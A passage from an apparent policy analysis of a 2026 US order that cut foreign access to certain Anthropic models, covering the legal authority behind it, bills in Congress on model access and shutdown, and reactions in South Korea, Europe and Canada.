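Nobody appears to have measured the harm, for example by counting flaws that went unfixed during the 18 days. It was probably small, since the models had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. A longer-lasting harm is that Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless requests.

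The order also did a poor job of screening out dangerous users. Christakis, who studies AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, observes that it denied access to a French engineer protecting a hospital but did not apply to an American cybercriminal. He quotes a former US official who told the New York Times it was "absurd" to allow exports of advanced chips to China while preventing Canadians from using a leading model inside the United States.

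### Private letters or public law

Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block a model. On June 12, it wrote that it wanted a statute to govern this power, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the models returned, it asked for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed binding tests before release in an essay that month, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Such a law would benefit Anthropic in one respect, because its competitors would also have to obey it.

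The administration dropped a plan for a 90-day review of new models after industry leaders objected, and its executive order of June 2 ruled out mandatory licensing. But R Street calls the letter to Anthropic "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed".

That is a little unfair, since the letter came three days after the release and applied to one company. The administration could say that a licensing system burdens every developer, while a letter burdens only a developer whose model has a reported problem. But this defense weakens once other developers change their plans to avoid a letter, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

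Christakis thinks officials used export controls because they had no other legal tool available. The Defense Production Act is for directing production, and emergency economic powers require a declared emergency with a substantial foreign source. No agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration acts against unsafe drugs. If he is right, a statute could fill this gap by letting the government withdraw an unsafe model from everyone, without sorting users by nationality.

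R Street worries more that a future administration could use the same kind of letter against any laboratory that becomes inconvenient, without publishing its criteria. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, made a milder complaint in ARLnow's *Beyer calls Trump administration’s approach to AI ‘haphazard’ after advanced models pulled* (2026). Published criteria would make the abuse R Street fears easier to spot. Officials would still want to be able to act within hours, and a law could allow that while requiring them to justify the decision to a court afterward.

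### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act is the bill that bears most directly on model access, though it is about rented chips. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* finds that the House's definition of "remote access" also appears to include software as a service, meaning finished programs used over the internet, such as Claude. If so, BIS would gain clear authority to restrict who may use American models.

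The Senate version covers only infrastructure as a service, the rental of raw computing power. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025), a sponsor, presented the bill as a way to stop adversaries from training models on advanced chips. IAPS wants the Senate to add services in which the provider manages the computers and the customer trains a model. It does not oppose also giving BIS power over finished models, but says Congress should then specify what the agency can and cannot control.

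A law based on the Senate text would not have supported the June order. The text applies only to items on the Commerce Control List, and Lutnick's letter did not add the two models to that list. It also restricts only the governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would not cover a Canadian programmer in Toronto or, on the public facts, SK Telecom.

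Other proposals would control models regardless of where the user comes from. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on a draft bill by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The bill would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. This is close to what Anthropic asked for. As of mid-September, the senators had not published the text, and negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government.

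Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A jailbreak like the one Amazon reported might not count as such an emergency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would define which incidents, models and companies the bill covers.

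Representative Bill Huizenga's draft would punish copying instead of restricting access. The government would identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract results from American models and consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Entity List, as Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports. Honest foreign customers would keep their access, but the government would have to work out who was behind the fraudulent accounts used for copying.

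Foreign customers might prefer a public law to a letter because they would know the conditions, but a law would not necessarily reassure them, since they would still depend on US government decisions. In September, technology industry groups opposed a bipartisan bill to require location tracking on advanced chips. They argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology does harm, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports such legislation, wants Congress to set AI export policy so that it does not depend on talks between the administration and China.

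### South Korea

*미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄* (Choi, 2026) reports that Korean organizations had been in Project Glasswing for about ten days when the order came and had barely begun to use the model. They therefore probably lost little work.

The participants may not have lost all access. Korean reports used only the name "Mythos", but the order did not cover the older Claude Mythos Preview, so participants could in principle have kept that model. SK Telecom was a separate case because it had reportedly lost its access earlier, at the White House's request.

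A science ministry official said the ministry was "currently verifying the facts" and discussing a response under the Office of National Security, according to *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026). Three days after that article, the ministry signed its memorandum of understanding with Anthropic.

Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told Nam that the US government now regards advanced AI as a military-grade asset and will share it only with countries it trusts. He wants Korea to use its strength in chip manufacturing to secure that trust, since no AI model can run without chips. Using chips as a bargaining tool would be risky because, although American AI companies need Korean memory chips, Samsung and SK hynix rely on American equipment and on US permission to ship it to their factories in China.

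The South Korean government's other option is to build its own models. The country already had a project to develop a national foundation model, a large general-purpose system, before the order. Lim doubts that it can replace the world's leading models and sees it more as a way to develop the domestic industry.

Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, wrote on Facebook in June that such incidents "can happen at any time". He repeated the warning on August 31 as the new standing vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, a minister-level post. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reported him as saying that controls on top models could return, and that unequal access to those models could create gaps between countries' capabilities.

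Ha wants Korea to keep the ability to make frontier models, but he called for a review of whether the existing project "remains viable" and left open replacing it with a new one. The June order gives Korea a good reason to want its own model but does not make one easier to build. A domestic model far behind Mythos would be a poor substitute when looking for software flaws.

### Europe and Canada

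French politicians from across the political spectrum reacted more angrily, in statements that Christakis collects. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the episode a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella, on the right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer and told reporters, "It is never a good idea to have one option".

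Christakis disagrees that the order was aimed at Europe. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone, and Americans lost the models too. He thinks the order singled out foreigners only because export law works that way. He also criticizes the suggestion that Europe is better off without such models, arguing that its banks and hospitals need them to find flaws before attackers do.

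His explanation fits the events of June 12 well but the later stages less well, because the first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American, and foreign partners had to wait for further talks. The government may not have been aiming at allies, but it chose to trust American organizations first. A European hospital that relied on the model would have lost access whatever the motive. CEPA's Rostoum says allied governments have no meaningful recourse if Washington cuts them off.

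### What foreign customers have done

The European Union's "tech sovereignty" program aims to expand data centers and chip production in Europe. It was launched earlier in June, before the order, so it was not a response to it. A Commission spokesperson said the episode further illustrated the need for the program, but the published accounts do not report that any government changed its budget because of the order, or that any customer canceled a contract with an American AI company.

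There is more evidence of a change in marketing. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that customers can run on their own computers, and advertised it as free of borders. Japan's Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that these releases, and one by the city government of Rio de Janeiro, were responses to US policy. Large models take too long to train for the order to have prompted the decision to build them, but it could have affected when they were released and how they were advertised. Even so, Sakana evidently thought that customers were worried about export controls.

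Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the loss of trust to be hard to repair. According to Axios, the research firm Gartner warned that governments would probably intervene this way again. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that open Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, because customers can run them with relatively little risk. But he also said no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centers or chip production to make the administration hesitate.
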